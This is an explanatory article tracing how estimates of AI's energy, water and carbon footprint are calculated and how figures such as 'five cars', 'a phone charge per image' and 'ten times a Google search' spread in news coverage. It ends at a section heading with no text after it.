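# News reporting on AI's energy and water use: how misleading figures spread and how they are corrected

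## How AI's electricity, water and carbon are estimated

News stories about AI's environmental impact often repeat the claim that one ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) found the figure or the comparison in 53 of 100 articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption.

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and 1,000 of them make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. AI models run in data centers, buildings full of servers that also handle web searches, video streaming and card payments. The servers use electricity, many of the buildings evaporate water to stay cool, and the power plants that supply them also use water and emit carbon dioxide. Operators have meters and utility bills for all this but rarely publish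 figures for a particular model. Most numbers in the press are therefore estimates by outsiders, and they depend heavily on scope, meaning what the estimate counts.

### Training, queries and meters

Training is the computing that produces a model, and inference is the computing that answers each request afterwards. A training run uses a great deal of energy once, while a query uses very little but happens billions of times a day. The usual estimate for training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is 1,287 megawatt-hours. At 4 Wh per answer, a common assumption for that model, the same electricity would cover about 320 million answers. Anyone who wants to add a share of the training energy to each query's figure has to guess how many queries the model will ever answer.

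The energy used per query also varies widely. Luccioni and colleagues list measurements of the energy that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, used for 1,000 queries, ranging from 0.06 Wh for a tiny text model to 3,426 Wh for a large one. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. It adds that video generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A per-query estimate from 2023 is therefore probably too high for the same query today and far too low for tasks such as video generation.

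Some figures are measured with a power meter or server sensors while the model runs. These measurements may cover only part of the equipment. The AI Energy Score benchmarks, for example, include only the electricity used by GPUs, which can be as little as half of a large data center's total. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, therefore allows for a true total up to twice the benchmark.

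Other figures, including all the national totals, are calculated using assumptions. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the US government's reference estimate, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They started from the number of servers that manufacturers had shipped, assumed how long each one lasts and how hard it works, multiplied by each server's power draw, and added storage, networks and cooling.

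The laboratory had no comprehensive metered data for either edition, so its estimates depend heavily on assumptions. For the 2024 edition, it assumed that AI servers answering queries run at 40% of their capacity on average, and it expected training to overtake inference in energy use by 2028. Industry experts then told the laboratory that 40% was much too high. In the 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), query servers reach only 20% by 2030, and training falls from about 35% of AI server power in 2024 to about 20% in 2030.

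Analysts use power usage effectiveness (PUE) to estimate a data center's total electricity use from that of its servers. PUE is the total divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.17 means that every kWh of computing takes another 0.17 kWh for cooling and losses. Smith and colleagues put the US average at 1.45 in 2024, but at 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment. Applying the US average to AI facilities would overstate their electricity use by about a quarter.

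Carbon emissions are estimated by multiplying the same electricity total by the emissions per kWh. Shehabi and colleagues give US data centers an average of 0.34 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh in 2023, so a 4 Wh answer at a PUE of 1.17 emits about 1.6 grams. That average reflects the mix of power plants on each local grid. Many companies instead credit themselves with the wind and solar power they buy under contract. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, notes that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft all report 100% renewable electricity. The same data center can have substantial emissions when they are calculated from the local grid and almost none when they are calculated from contracts.

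### Water at the data center and at the power plant

Estimating water use takes more care than estimating electricity use because "water use" commonly refers to either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a source, including any it later returns. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, warns that figures are often published without specifying which of the two was measured.

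Data centers usually consume most of the water they withdraw. Cooley and Shimabuku gathered reports from 36 facilities that gave both numbers, and the median facility consumed 74% of what it withdrew, with a range of 10% to 94%. Power plants consume a much smaller share, since many of them pass river water through once and return nearly all of it. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the claim that 10 to 50 chatbot answers use a bottle of water, cites US averages of 43.8 liters withdrawn and 3.1 liters consumed per kWh generated. The power-plant part of the water footprint is therefore 14 times as large when it is measured by withdrawal instead of consumption.

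Data centers use water directly, mostly for cooling, and indirectly, mainly at the power plants that supply their electricity. Chip factories use water too, but Li and colleagues left them out of their GPT-3 calculation for lack of public data. The industry measures direct use by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters used on site per kWh of computing. Koomey notes in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* that operators can report WUE based on either consumption or withdrawal. Shehabi and colleagues modeled a US average of 0.36 liters per kWh for 2023. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a separate study that puts data centers built for AI at about 1.8 liters per kWh, because densely packed AI servers need more cooling.

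A low WUE does not prove that a data center is sparing with water. Air-cooled chillers evaporate nothing on site but need more electricity, so some of the water use moves to the power plant. A fuller estimate has to include both places, and Li and colleagues do so with a short formula:

water per query = server energy × (WUE + PUE × liters of water per kWh generated)

WUE multiplies only the servers' energy because the industry defines it that way. The second term includes PUE because the power plant has to supply the whole building, including cooling.

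For GPT-3 the server energy comes from a remark in OpenAI's own paper on the model, that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kWh. Li and colleagues took one page's worth, 0.004 kWh or 4 Wh, for a medium-length exchange: up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. Microsoft, whose data centers ran the model, reported an average WUE of 0.55 and a PUE of 1.17 for its US sites. For the power plants they used 3.142 liters consumed per kWh. The sum then goes:

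- on site, 0.004 × 0.55 = 0.0022 liters, or 2.2 mL
- at power plants, 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.142 = 0.0147 liters, or 14.7 mL
- together 16.9 mL, so a 500 mL bottle covers 29.6 answers

Most of the bottle, 87% of it, never goes near a data center. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for other places where Microsoft had or planned data centers, and the answer moved a long way:

| Location | WUE | PUE | Liters per kWh generated | On site (mL) | Power plants (mL) | Answers per 500 mL |
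|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.02 | 1.19 | 1.476 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 70.4 |
| Virginia | 0.14 | 1.14 | 2.385 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 43.7 |
| US average | 0.55 | 1.17 | 3.142 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 29.6 |
| Arizona | 1.63 | 1.18 | 4.959 | 6.5 | 23.4 | 16.7 |
| Washington State | 0.95 | 1.15 | 9.501 | 3.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

"Making AI Less Thirsty" summarized its range of estimates for GPT-3 as a bottle of water for "roughly 10-50 medium-length responses". The claim that AI uses a bottle of water per email comes from a separate calculation for a later model, GPT-4.

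The formula is sound as accounting, but its weakest input is the 4 Wh figure, which is based on one sentence about a 2020 model. Li and colleagues thought it too low, and cited tests on newer hardware in which models of 70 billion and 180 billion parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion) needed about 10 and 16 Wh per request when they had to respond quickly. Later estimates are lower. Ritchie finds that company statements and independent estimates have converged on about 0.3 Wh for a typical text query. At that value, with the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 1.3 mL per answer, or nearly 400 answers per bottle.

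Leaving out some water use can lower an estimate further. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes that Google's widely quoted figure of 0.26 mL per typical text prompt covers only water used on-site.

### The reservoir question

Washington State's row is extreme because hydroelectric dams supply most of the state's electricity. A dam turns a stretch of river into a lake with a much larger surface, from which more water evaporates. Both Li and colleagues and Shehabi and colleagues count that evaporation as water consumed to make electricity. If the estimate used the national figure for water per kWh instead of the state's own, an answer there would use about 18 mL, close to the US average, instead of 47.5 mL.

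There is a reasonable case for counting this water, because it is gone from the river and users downstream cannot have it. Leaving it out would suggest that hydropower consumes almost no water, which is not true in a dry basin.

Counting all of a reservoir's evaporation as hydropower's water use is disputed. Most large reservoirs also store drinking and irrigation water, control floods, or are used for boating and tourism, and researchers have no agreed rule for dividing the evaporation among these purposes. Assigning half of it to electricity instead of all of it halves the hydropower figure. Without the dam, the river and the vegetation on its banks would still have lost some water. An existing reservoir also evaporates at much the same rate whether or not a data center buys its power. An indirect water figure for a data center in a region with many dams is therefore an assigned share of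 the system's water, not a forecast of how much would stay in the river if the data center closed.

The choice also affects national figures. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that 4.52 liters of water are consumed per kWh of electricity used by US data centers. ITIF objects that the estimate ignores power purchase contracts and on-site generation, which may include more wind and solar, a limitation that the laboratory's report acknowledges. ITIF also compares the estimate with US Geological Survey figures for thermal power plants, which boil water to drive turbines. Those figures, 1.2 to 1.4 million gallons a day per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kWh), work out at roughly 1.7 to 1.9 liters per kWh. Wind and solar farms use very little water, so an average of 4.5 can only come from substantial reservoir evaporation or a much higher estimate for thermal plants.

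The choice of method affects estimates of water withdrawal even more. Li and colleagues follow the usual practice of leaving out water that flows through hydroelectric turbines. They note that a method that includes it raises the US average from 43.8 to 386 liters per kWh.

Estimates of the ratio of indirect to direct water use vary. Cooley and Shimabuku found studies that put indirect use at 2.4 to 12 times direct use. The estimate by Shehabi and colleagues is at the top of that range. According to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard attributed about three-quarters of the water used by 472 large US data centers to electricity, which makes indirect use about three times direct use.

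### What companies disclose

Outsiders would not need most of these assumptions if developers published their own measurements. Luccioni and colleagues checked how many do, using a list by the research group Epoch AI of 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025. They sorted the models by whether the developer stated energy use or emissions (direct disclosure), released enough for others to estimate them, such as the amount of computing or the model itself (indirect disclosure), or did neither.

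A review of notable AI models found no direct disclosure of energy use or emissions before 2019. Disclosure peaked in 2022, when 10% of the year's notable models came with some energy or emissions figure, then fell sharply as commercial developers stopped describing how they trained their models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models on the list disclosed nothing useful. The 10% overstates how many models had measured figures, because it includes those whose developers multiplied a chip's rated power by a national average for carbon.

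Luccioni and colleagues also examined which models people use, with May 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to many models. Of the 20 most used models, one had direct disclosure and three had indirect disclosure. Measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, 84% of use was of models with no disclosure, 14% was of models with indirect disclosure and 2% was of the one model with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's traffic is only a sample and excludes use of ChatGPT's own app. But ChatGPT's models also had no disclosure at the time, so a fuller count would hardly have shown a larger share of use with disclosure.

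Newer evidence is not much more encouraging, and it concerns buildings more than models. In 2026, Cooley and Shimabuku could find water withdrawal figures for only 65 facilities worldwide, and it was unclear from the sources whether a "facility" was one building or a whole campus. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on AI's water footprint, reports that less than a third of data center operators measure WUE. Koomey's review covers the twenty largest operators, but it has to rely on averages across each company's whole fleet, which do not separate AI from other uses. The IEA was still asking technology companies for more systematic disclosure in 2026.

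### Current totals

In the newest official estimate for the United States, Smith and colleagues found that all data centers together used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. They expected growth of 22% in 2025, which would bring the total to about 234 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues attributed a little over 40 of the 176 TWh used by data centers in 2023 to AI servers, just under a quarter, not counting cooling. AI's share has certainly grown since, and Smith and colleagues expect it to reach 55% by 2030.

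The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of all electricity and 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centers rose 50%. Ritchie, working from the IEA's data, estimates that those centers used 155 TWh, about a third of the data center total and 0.5% of the world's electricity. The line between AI-focused and ordinary data centers is blurry, since ordinary ones run some AI too.

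Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water directly in 2023 and nearly 800 billion indirectly. These are still the latest official figures, because the 2026 update has no new water estimate. There is no official figure for AI's share. In *How thirsty is AI?*, the writer Andy Masley estimates that AI in the US directly used about 4 billion gallons (15 billion liters) in 2024, by assuming that AI accounts for a given share of the total.

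The IEA's 2025 estimate for the whole world was about 560 billion liters a year, two-thirds of it from electricity generation, according to The Water Network, a website for water professionals. That is less than the American figure alone. The two estimates must cover different things, because the IEA's implies about 1 liter per kWh of electricity, compared with Berkeley's 4.52. If the IEA left out reservoir evaporation, one would expect a gap of roughly this size, though other differences in method may contribute.

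Ritchie assumes 10 billion chatbot queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each, which comes to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Training explains some of the rest, but the largest single runs with published figures used less than 1 TWh each. Image and video generation, AI summaries in search results, advertising, content moderation and office software presumably account for much of the remainder. Companies do not publish the breakdown, so outsiders don't know how much electricity goes to each use.

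## When an extreme case is reported as typical: "five cars" and the phone charge

An early figure for AI's carbon emissions that spread widely was about training. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported, under a headline about "a single AI model", that training could emit nearly five times as much carbon as an average American car does in its lifetime. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) had estimated the figure behind the story, 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. It was for neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. Their smallest estimate for training a model was 26 pounds, a little more than a car emits by burning a gallon of fuel.

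### How the estimate reached 626,155 pounds

Strubell and colleagues, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to show other language researchers how much carbon dioxide their experiments produced. They ran four well-known language models for up to a day each and recorded the power the chips drew. They multiplied that power by the developers' published training times, then by a PUE of 1.58 and by the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh. The 26 pounds was for the small version of the Transformer, a translation model. The larger version came to 192 pounds, and BERT, a language model from Google, came to 1,438.

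For the search they had to rely on a paper by David So and colleagues at Google, who had used one to find an improved design called the Evolved Transformer. So's team reported a total of 979 million training steps. An ordinary training run of the larger Transformer took 300,000 steps, or 84 hours on a server with eight GPUs. Strubell and colleagues in effect treated the search as 3,263 of those runs:

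- 979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours on the eight-GPU server
- 274,120 hours × 1.51543 kW × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh
- 656,347 kWh × 0.954 = 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" puts a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, about a fifth of its AI total, hence the "five cars". The car's total includes building the car, while the AI total covers only electricity, not making the chips. MIT Technology Review nevertheless called the research a "life cycle assessment".

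### From a table to a headline

According to Luccioni and colleagues, the number spread beyond the research community through a tweet. One of the paper's authors posted a table comparing the AI estimates with those for a flight, a year of human life and a car, and news outlets including MIT Technology Review and Forbes reported on it.

The table made the mistake easy to make. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", it listed the larger Transformer at 192 pounds and, directly below, "w/ neural architecture search" at 626,155. Specialists would have known that the second row described a different kind of job, but most other people would have seen a very large number under a heading about training one model.

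MIT Technology Review explained the difference, but well down the article. It described neural architecture search as an extraordinarily resource-intensive tuning process and added that without it, the model with the highest emissions, BERT, produced roughly 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. The site's subscriber notice now appears above that passage, so non-subscribers may see only the broad claim.

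Sites that passed the story on mostly kept the headline and dropped the explanation. Slashdot's *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon* copied the opening. Boing Boing's *Training a modest machine-learning model uses more carbon* (2019), published a day after the original, applied the five-car comparison to a different number, 78,468 pounds. This was the estimate for six months of work in which Strubell and colleagues trained 4,789 versions of their own model, and it is about 60% of the figure for one car. One short summary, the newsletter item *AI's Steep Energy Cost*, got it right by giving both the 26 pounds and the 626,155 pounds and saying which one involved the search.

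People in the field also repeated the broad version. In late 2020 an AI researcher wrote in The Conversation that by some estimates "training an AI model" emits as much as building and driving five cars. Martineau, writing for MIT News, applied the 626,000-pound figure to "a large deep-learning model".

### The rebuttal

An early rebuttal corrected the wrong input. CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019) put the search's emissions at about 10 tons, on the grounds that Google bought renewable power and offsets. It used a rate of around 0.033 pounds per kWh. Multiplying the original 656,347 kWh by that rate gives about 10 tons, so the article seems to have kept the energy estimate and changed only the carbon rate.

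The error was in the energy estimate. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the search's energy use from Google's own records. Patterson's team included everyone who had run the search. To save time and money, So's team had tested designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training throughout, on different chips from those So's team used and in an average data center.

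| Input | Assumed in 2019 | What Google used | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained at each step | Larger Transformer | Small Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Batch size (data processed per step) | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times |
| Chips | Nvidia P100 GPUs | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 times |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Carbon per kWh | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | None |

Together, the two errors about the size of the task inflated the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Correcting them lowers it from 284 tons to 15.2. Chips and cooling account for another factor of about 4.7 (Patterson and colleagues round it to 5), for a total factor of 88. They calculate that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tons, about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions.

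Clean electricity does not explain the gap between the two carbon figures. The search ran in Georgia, where the power was about as carbon-intensive as the US average. The energy estimate was also 88 times too high, at 656 megawatt-hours compared with Google's figure of 7.5, and renewable energy accounting does not affect those numbers.

Google had an interest in a low number. In late 2020 it had also forced out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in a conflict over a paper that cited the 2019 estimate as evidence. Fortune (2021) noted that Jeff Dean, the research chief whom Gebru's supporters blamed, helped write the rebuttal. The factor of 4.7 relies on Google's own measurements, but the factor of 18.7 doesn't depend on trusting the company, because the size of the task is in the paper that So's team published in 2019.

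### Strubell's reply

Strubell has replied at least twice. In *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, a podcast episode recorded in October 2023 (Bender and Hanna, 2023), Strubell accepted that the estimate was wrong for "this specific sort of one thing at Google", but said that the paper had stated its assumptions about hardware and electricity and that researchers have to estimate when companies publish nothing. In a Twitter thread, Strubell called the estimate completely reasonable given what was public in 2019, and said Google's figures were "technically more correct", but mainly because its researchers had proprietary data. Strubell, a graduate student when the paper came out, also thought it inappropriate for much more senior people to keep returning to the error, and felt the argument drew attention away from newer and larger models.

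The point about proprietary data holds for the chips and the data center, but the larger error was about the size of the task, which the search paper did describe. Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered over several of its subsections and hard to piece together.

The reply could have drawn more support for the complaint about secrecy from Strubell and colleagues' own results. Their full table had a row for the search on GPUs and another for the search on Google's TPU chips. The TPU row listed 32,623 hours, almost exactly what Google later confirmed, but they left power and carbon blank because the chip's power draw wasn't public. Google has since given an average of 208 watts. With that number, the 2019 formula yields about 10,200 pounds of emissions, or 8% of a car's lifetime emissions. If the power draw had been public, the paper could have included a nearly correct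 estimate, and the "five cars" comparison would not have appeared. Strubell and colleagues did have a warning that the GPU estimate was too high, though, because their table listed the search at about twenty times the price on GPUs as on TPUs.

### Too high and too broad

The "five cars" figure was exaggerated by an error and also misframed, meaning it was presented as measuring something it did not. Correcting the arithmetic would still have left the headline misleading. Researchers run a search once for a kind of problem and then reuse the resulting design many times, so readers would learn little about training a model from even an accurate estimate for the search. Patterson and colleagues compare the mistake to using a supercomputer to design an efficient light bulb and then attributing the whole simulation to every bulb sold.

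Presenting the search as typical model training was more misleading than the 88-fold error in the estimate. By the 2019 paper's own numbers, the search emitted 435 times as much as training BERT and about 3,260 times as much as training the larger Transformer.

Google's researchers later combined the two faults into one number. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that training the Evolved Transformer emits only 2.4 kg, 120,000 times less than the 284 tons that some papers had taken for its training emissions. Patterson (2022) repeated this on Google's blog in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*. The 2.4 kg figure deducts clean power that Google bought for its Iowa data center. The 2021 paper also gives the emissions before that deduction, 14.3 kg, which is about 20,000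 times less than 284 tons. The ratio between the energy figures, 656,347 kWh and 30 kWh, is nearly the same. The difference is still enormous, but choosing to deduct the clean power made the reported ratio six times larger, and few readers of the blog would have noticed that choice.

### Why five cars is now too low for large models

Some training runs had already exceeded the five-car figure when Google published its rebuttal. The 2021 paper includes an emissions estimate of 552 tons for GPT-3, or nearly ten cars. Patterson and colleagues included GPT-3 because Strubell suggested adding data on large models, and they thank Strubell for the suggestion.

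Companies have since reported much higher emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's figure of 1,247.61 tons for its Gemma 2 models and Meta's of 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family. At the 2019 paper's rate, these equal the emissions of about 22 and 200 cars. Both totals cover several models, so they aren't the footprint of "a single AI model" either.

Energy is easier to compare than carbon. Luccioni and colleagues list pretraining figures from 0.8 megawatt-hours, for a tiny research model called OLMo 20M, to 3,500 megawatt-hours, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is more than five times the inflated 2019 estimate and over 460 times what the search actually used. Because the range is more than 4,000 to 1, no single figure can represent the energy used to train an AI model. The five-cars figure is far too high for most models researchers train and far too low for those behind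 popular chatbots.

Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues liken the 2019 search to today's large pretraining runs because few organizations can afford either and others reuse the results. A large run is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but it can be a reasonable guide to the models most people use, if the report names the model.

Larger models have not made the five-car claim accurate, but news outlets kept repeating it after the rebuttal. In April 2021 VentureBeat reported both the 18.7-fold and the 88-fold errors, and Fortune also covered the rebuttal. Two and a half years later, a Fortune (2023) article about a "doomer narrative" on AI's emissions gave 284 tons and the five-car comparison as the emissions from training a single AI model. Luccioni and colleagues still found the comparison in 9% of the articles on ChatGPT's energy use that they sampled in 2025.

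### One image, one phone charge

In December 2023 a similar claim spread about the energy used to run AI rather than train it. A typical headline was Gizmodo's *Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone*. The research was published in *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023). Strubell also co-wrote the "five cars" study.

This time the measurement was sound. The researchers ran 88 models on ten kinds of task, 1,000 requests at a time, and recorded the electricity they used. For image generation, they tested the eight most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The least efficient, Stable Diffusion XL, used 11.49 kWh for 1,000 images, or about 11.5 Wh each. The median was 1.35 Wh, and the models that used the most energy raised the mean to 2.9 Wh. The comparison to a full phone charge therefore applied to one model,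 which used more than eight times the median.

The preprint, the version that reporters saw, attributed the phone-charge comparison to "the least efficient image generation model", according to a passage quoted in a forum comment by RobotToaster. MIT Technology Review's article changed this to "a powerful AI model", as the text reposted by Genetic Literacy Project (2024) shows. A passage quoted by Axbom (2023) names Stable Diffusion XL, but for a different comparison, which equates the carbon from generating 1,000 images with that from driving 4.1 miles. Gizmodo wrote that Dall-E and Midjourney may produce more carbon than driving four miles. The researchers had tested neither, and Gizmodo's sentence left out the 1,000 images.

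The phone-charge figure later fell by almost half, though no one had measured the images again. The preprint used the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that charging a phone takes 0.012 kWh, which made 1,000 images equal to about 950 charges. In January 2024 the agency changed its estimate to 0.022 kWh. The version that Luccioni and colleagues published that June gives 522 charges, or "around half a charge" per image, and explains the change in a footnote. With the new estimate, an image from the median model takes about 6% of a charge. Genetic Literacy Project reposted the claim that an image takes a full charge in April 2024, three months after the agency's change.

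The test's energy figures are probably higher than a busy commercial service's would be, because the researchers sent requests one at a time instead of in batches and included the idle power of the server's other seven GPUs. The driving comparison, however, may understate emissions. It uses 1,594 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 images, which works out to 139 grams per kWh, but the paper gives 297.6 grams per kWh for the Oregon grid where the test ran. At that rate, the driving distance would be nearly nine miles.

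Current estimates are close to the old median. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy figures, lists a reference value of 1.2 Wh for one image, about 5% of a phone charge, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh. The evidence is thin, with four estimates from two sources. Some newer AI tasks use far more energy than the 2023 headlines claimed for an image. The database's only estimate for a task delegated to an AI agent is 150 Wh, or nearly seven phone charges, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

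## How a passing remark became "ten times a Google search"

The claim that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, combines two figures, neither of which was a measurement of ChatGPT. The energy use of a search came from a 2009 Google blog post, and the factor of ten came from a remark about cost that the chairman of Google's parent company made in 2023. A researcher multiplied the two in a short commentary that October, using a rough cost estimate as a cross-check. By the following May, the IEA, Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research with electricity companies, had all published the result.

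### Google's figure for a search

Google (2009) published its search figure to rebut a claim that one search emits 7 grams of carbon dioxide and takes half the energy of boiling a kettle. It said an average search takes 0.3 Wh and emits about 0.2 grams. Google counted the work its servers do beforehand, such as building the search index. It left out the user's computer, which it said would use more energy during the search than Google did.

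Outsiders could not check Google's figure because, as the trade publication Computing noted the next day, Google disclosed neither its energy use nor how many servers it had. In 2019 a Sunday Times columnist wrote that one search could power a low-energy bulb for an hour. Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?* used Google's figure to put the time at 108 seconds, but warned that the figure was a decade old and that searches might have become more efficient since.

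Google was defending itself in 2009, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure for the energy used by a search. When people later divided a chatbot's energy use by that figure, the result made the chatbot seem to use a lot of energy.

### A remark about cost

In February 2023 Reuters interviewed John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a story about how chatbots might affect Google's profits. VOA carried the story as *Google Grits Over AI Costs*. Hennessy said, in the reporters' paraphrase, that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search, though fine-tuning would soon reduce the expense. He called the cost of answering queries "a couple year problem at worst".

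The rest of the story is also about money. Morgan Stanley estimated that a Google search cost about a fifth of a cent. The Japan Times (2023) ran the same story and included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that a ChatGPT conversation cost a couple of cents or more. Two cents is ten times a fifth of a cent, so Hennessy's ratio was plausible as a statement about cost. The story mentions electricity in one sentence, after the billions of dollars that companies spend on chips.

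### From cost to watt-hours

Alex de Vries, a PhD candidate in Amsterdam who also runs a research company called Digiconomist, turned the remark into an energy figure. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a four-page commentary in the energy journal Joule, he multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh per search by Hennessy's factor of ten and got about 3 Wh. He cited both sources but left out Hennessy's expectation that the cost would fall quickly, and the age of the search figure appears only in the reference list.

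The multiplication assumes that electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a search as of a chatbot's answer. The assumption has some merit, since chip and electricity costs both rise with the amount of computing, but electricity was a small part of the total cost. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, an estimate of ChatGPT's running costs by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, assumed $1 for each hour of GPU time. A GPU in the servers it described draws about 0.8 kW, so at 10 cents per kWh, electricity would account for 8 cents of that dollar. The ratio of energy use could therefore be quite different from the ratio of costs.

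De Vries also used the SemiAnalysis estimate to check the result. SemiAnalysis had calculated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to give 13 million daily users 15 answers each, or 195 million answers a day. De Vries added the power draw of each server:

- 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = about 564,000 kWh a day
- 564,000 kWh ÷ 195 million answers = 2.9 Wh per answer

This confirms the 3 Wh figure less strongly than it appears to, because SemiAnalysis had guessed most of the inputs and invited readers to challenge them. It assumed that an average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and that the hardware sat idle half the time. De Vries assumed that every server drew full power around the clock, so he wrote "at most, 2.9 Wh".

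Luccioni and colleagues trace the 3 Wh figure to Hennessy's remark alone, which is slightly too simple. The most widespread version of the claim compares 2.9 Wh with 0.3 Wh, and the 2.9 comes from the SemiAnalysis cost model, so the claim would probably have existed without Hennessy. Both versions use Google's 2009 figure for the search, and the claim could not have taken this form without it.

De Vries did not present the number as alarming in itself. He considered a scenario in which every Google search became a chatbot exchange and Google's AI used as much electricity as Ireland, but argued that this was unlikely because the servers alone would cost about $100 billion. He ended the commentary by warning against both overly pessimistic and overly optimistic expectations. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* called the commentary a "peer-reviewed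 analysis", which made a few lines of arithmetic sound like more substantial research.

### Three institutions repeat it

The IEA used the figures in *Electricity 2024*, its annual report on electricity markets. Data Center Frontier's *IEA Study Sees AI, Cryptocurrency Doubling Data Center Energy Consumption by 2026* quotes the passage, which compares 0.3 Wh for a typical Google search with 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request but omits the words "at most". The IEA added that switching from searches to ChatGPT requests would take "almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year" at 9 billion searches a day, a number de Vries had also used.

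The IEA's total appears to contain a small mistake. Nine billion requests a day at 2.9 Wh come to 9.5 TWh a year, but the searches they replace already use about 1 TWh, so the additional electricity would be 8.5 TWh. In its next sentence, the IEA wrote that counting AI servers gives a more comprehensive forecast. The comparison with a search was an illustration, but it was the part people repeated. S&P Global, for example, reported the two watt-hour figures as facts.

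The Goldman Sachs article *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (Goldman Sachs, 2024) opens by stating that a ChatGPT query needs "nearly 10 times as much electricity" as a Google search, and that this difference will bring "a coming sea change" in power use. Several paragraphs later, it credits the IEA for the underlying figures of 2.9 and 0.3 Wh. It doesn't mention that the figures are rough or that one of them dates from 2009.

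Two weeks later, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) included the comparison among its key messages. It cited de Vries directly and reproduced his comparison of estimates in a chart. The white paper said AI queries "are estimated to require" ten times the electricity of traditional Google queries. The press release, EPRI (2024), omitted "estimated" and said that AI queries "require approximately ten times the electricity of traditional internet searches". By then, a rough upper limit for ChatGPT in early 2023 had become a statement about AI queries in general.

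Reporters could now cite an institution without looking at the commentary. *Data centers may use 9 percent of US electricity by 2030* (Quinn, 2024), an E&E News story on EPRI's paper, applied the ratio to "popular AI software". *Power grab* (2024), a story from the German news agency dpa published in The Star, attributed the ratio to recent reports by Goldman Sachs and EPRI and added that EPRI was echoing the IEA. Rappler's *AI will account for 19% of data center power demand by 2028* (2024) cited Goldman Sachs for the ratio and the IEA for the watt-hour figures. The Public's Radio carried a story that cited only Goldman Sachs.

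Of the three authorities in the dpa story, Goldman Sachs had taken its numbers from the IEA, and EPRI had taken its numbers from de Vries. The IEA's numbers match de Vries's to the decimal. None of the three had measured ChatGPT, but a reader of the story could reasonably have thought they were independent sources.

*From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the claim the "10x Myth" and likens it to the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. It mainly objects that the Reuters story left "cost" undefined and was never a suitable basis for a calculation. It credits de Vries with citing his sources. It also misstates the claim as a comparison between generative AI and "traditional AI or machine learning", whereas Hennessy, de Vries and Goldman Sachs had all compared a chatbot with a search.

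### How often news articles used it

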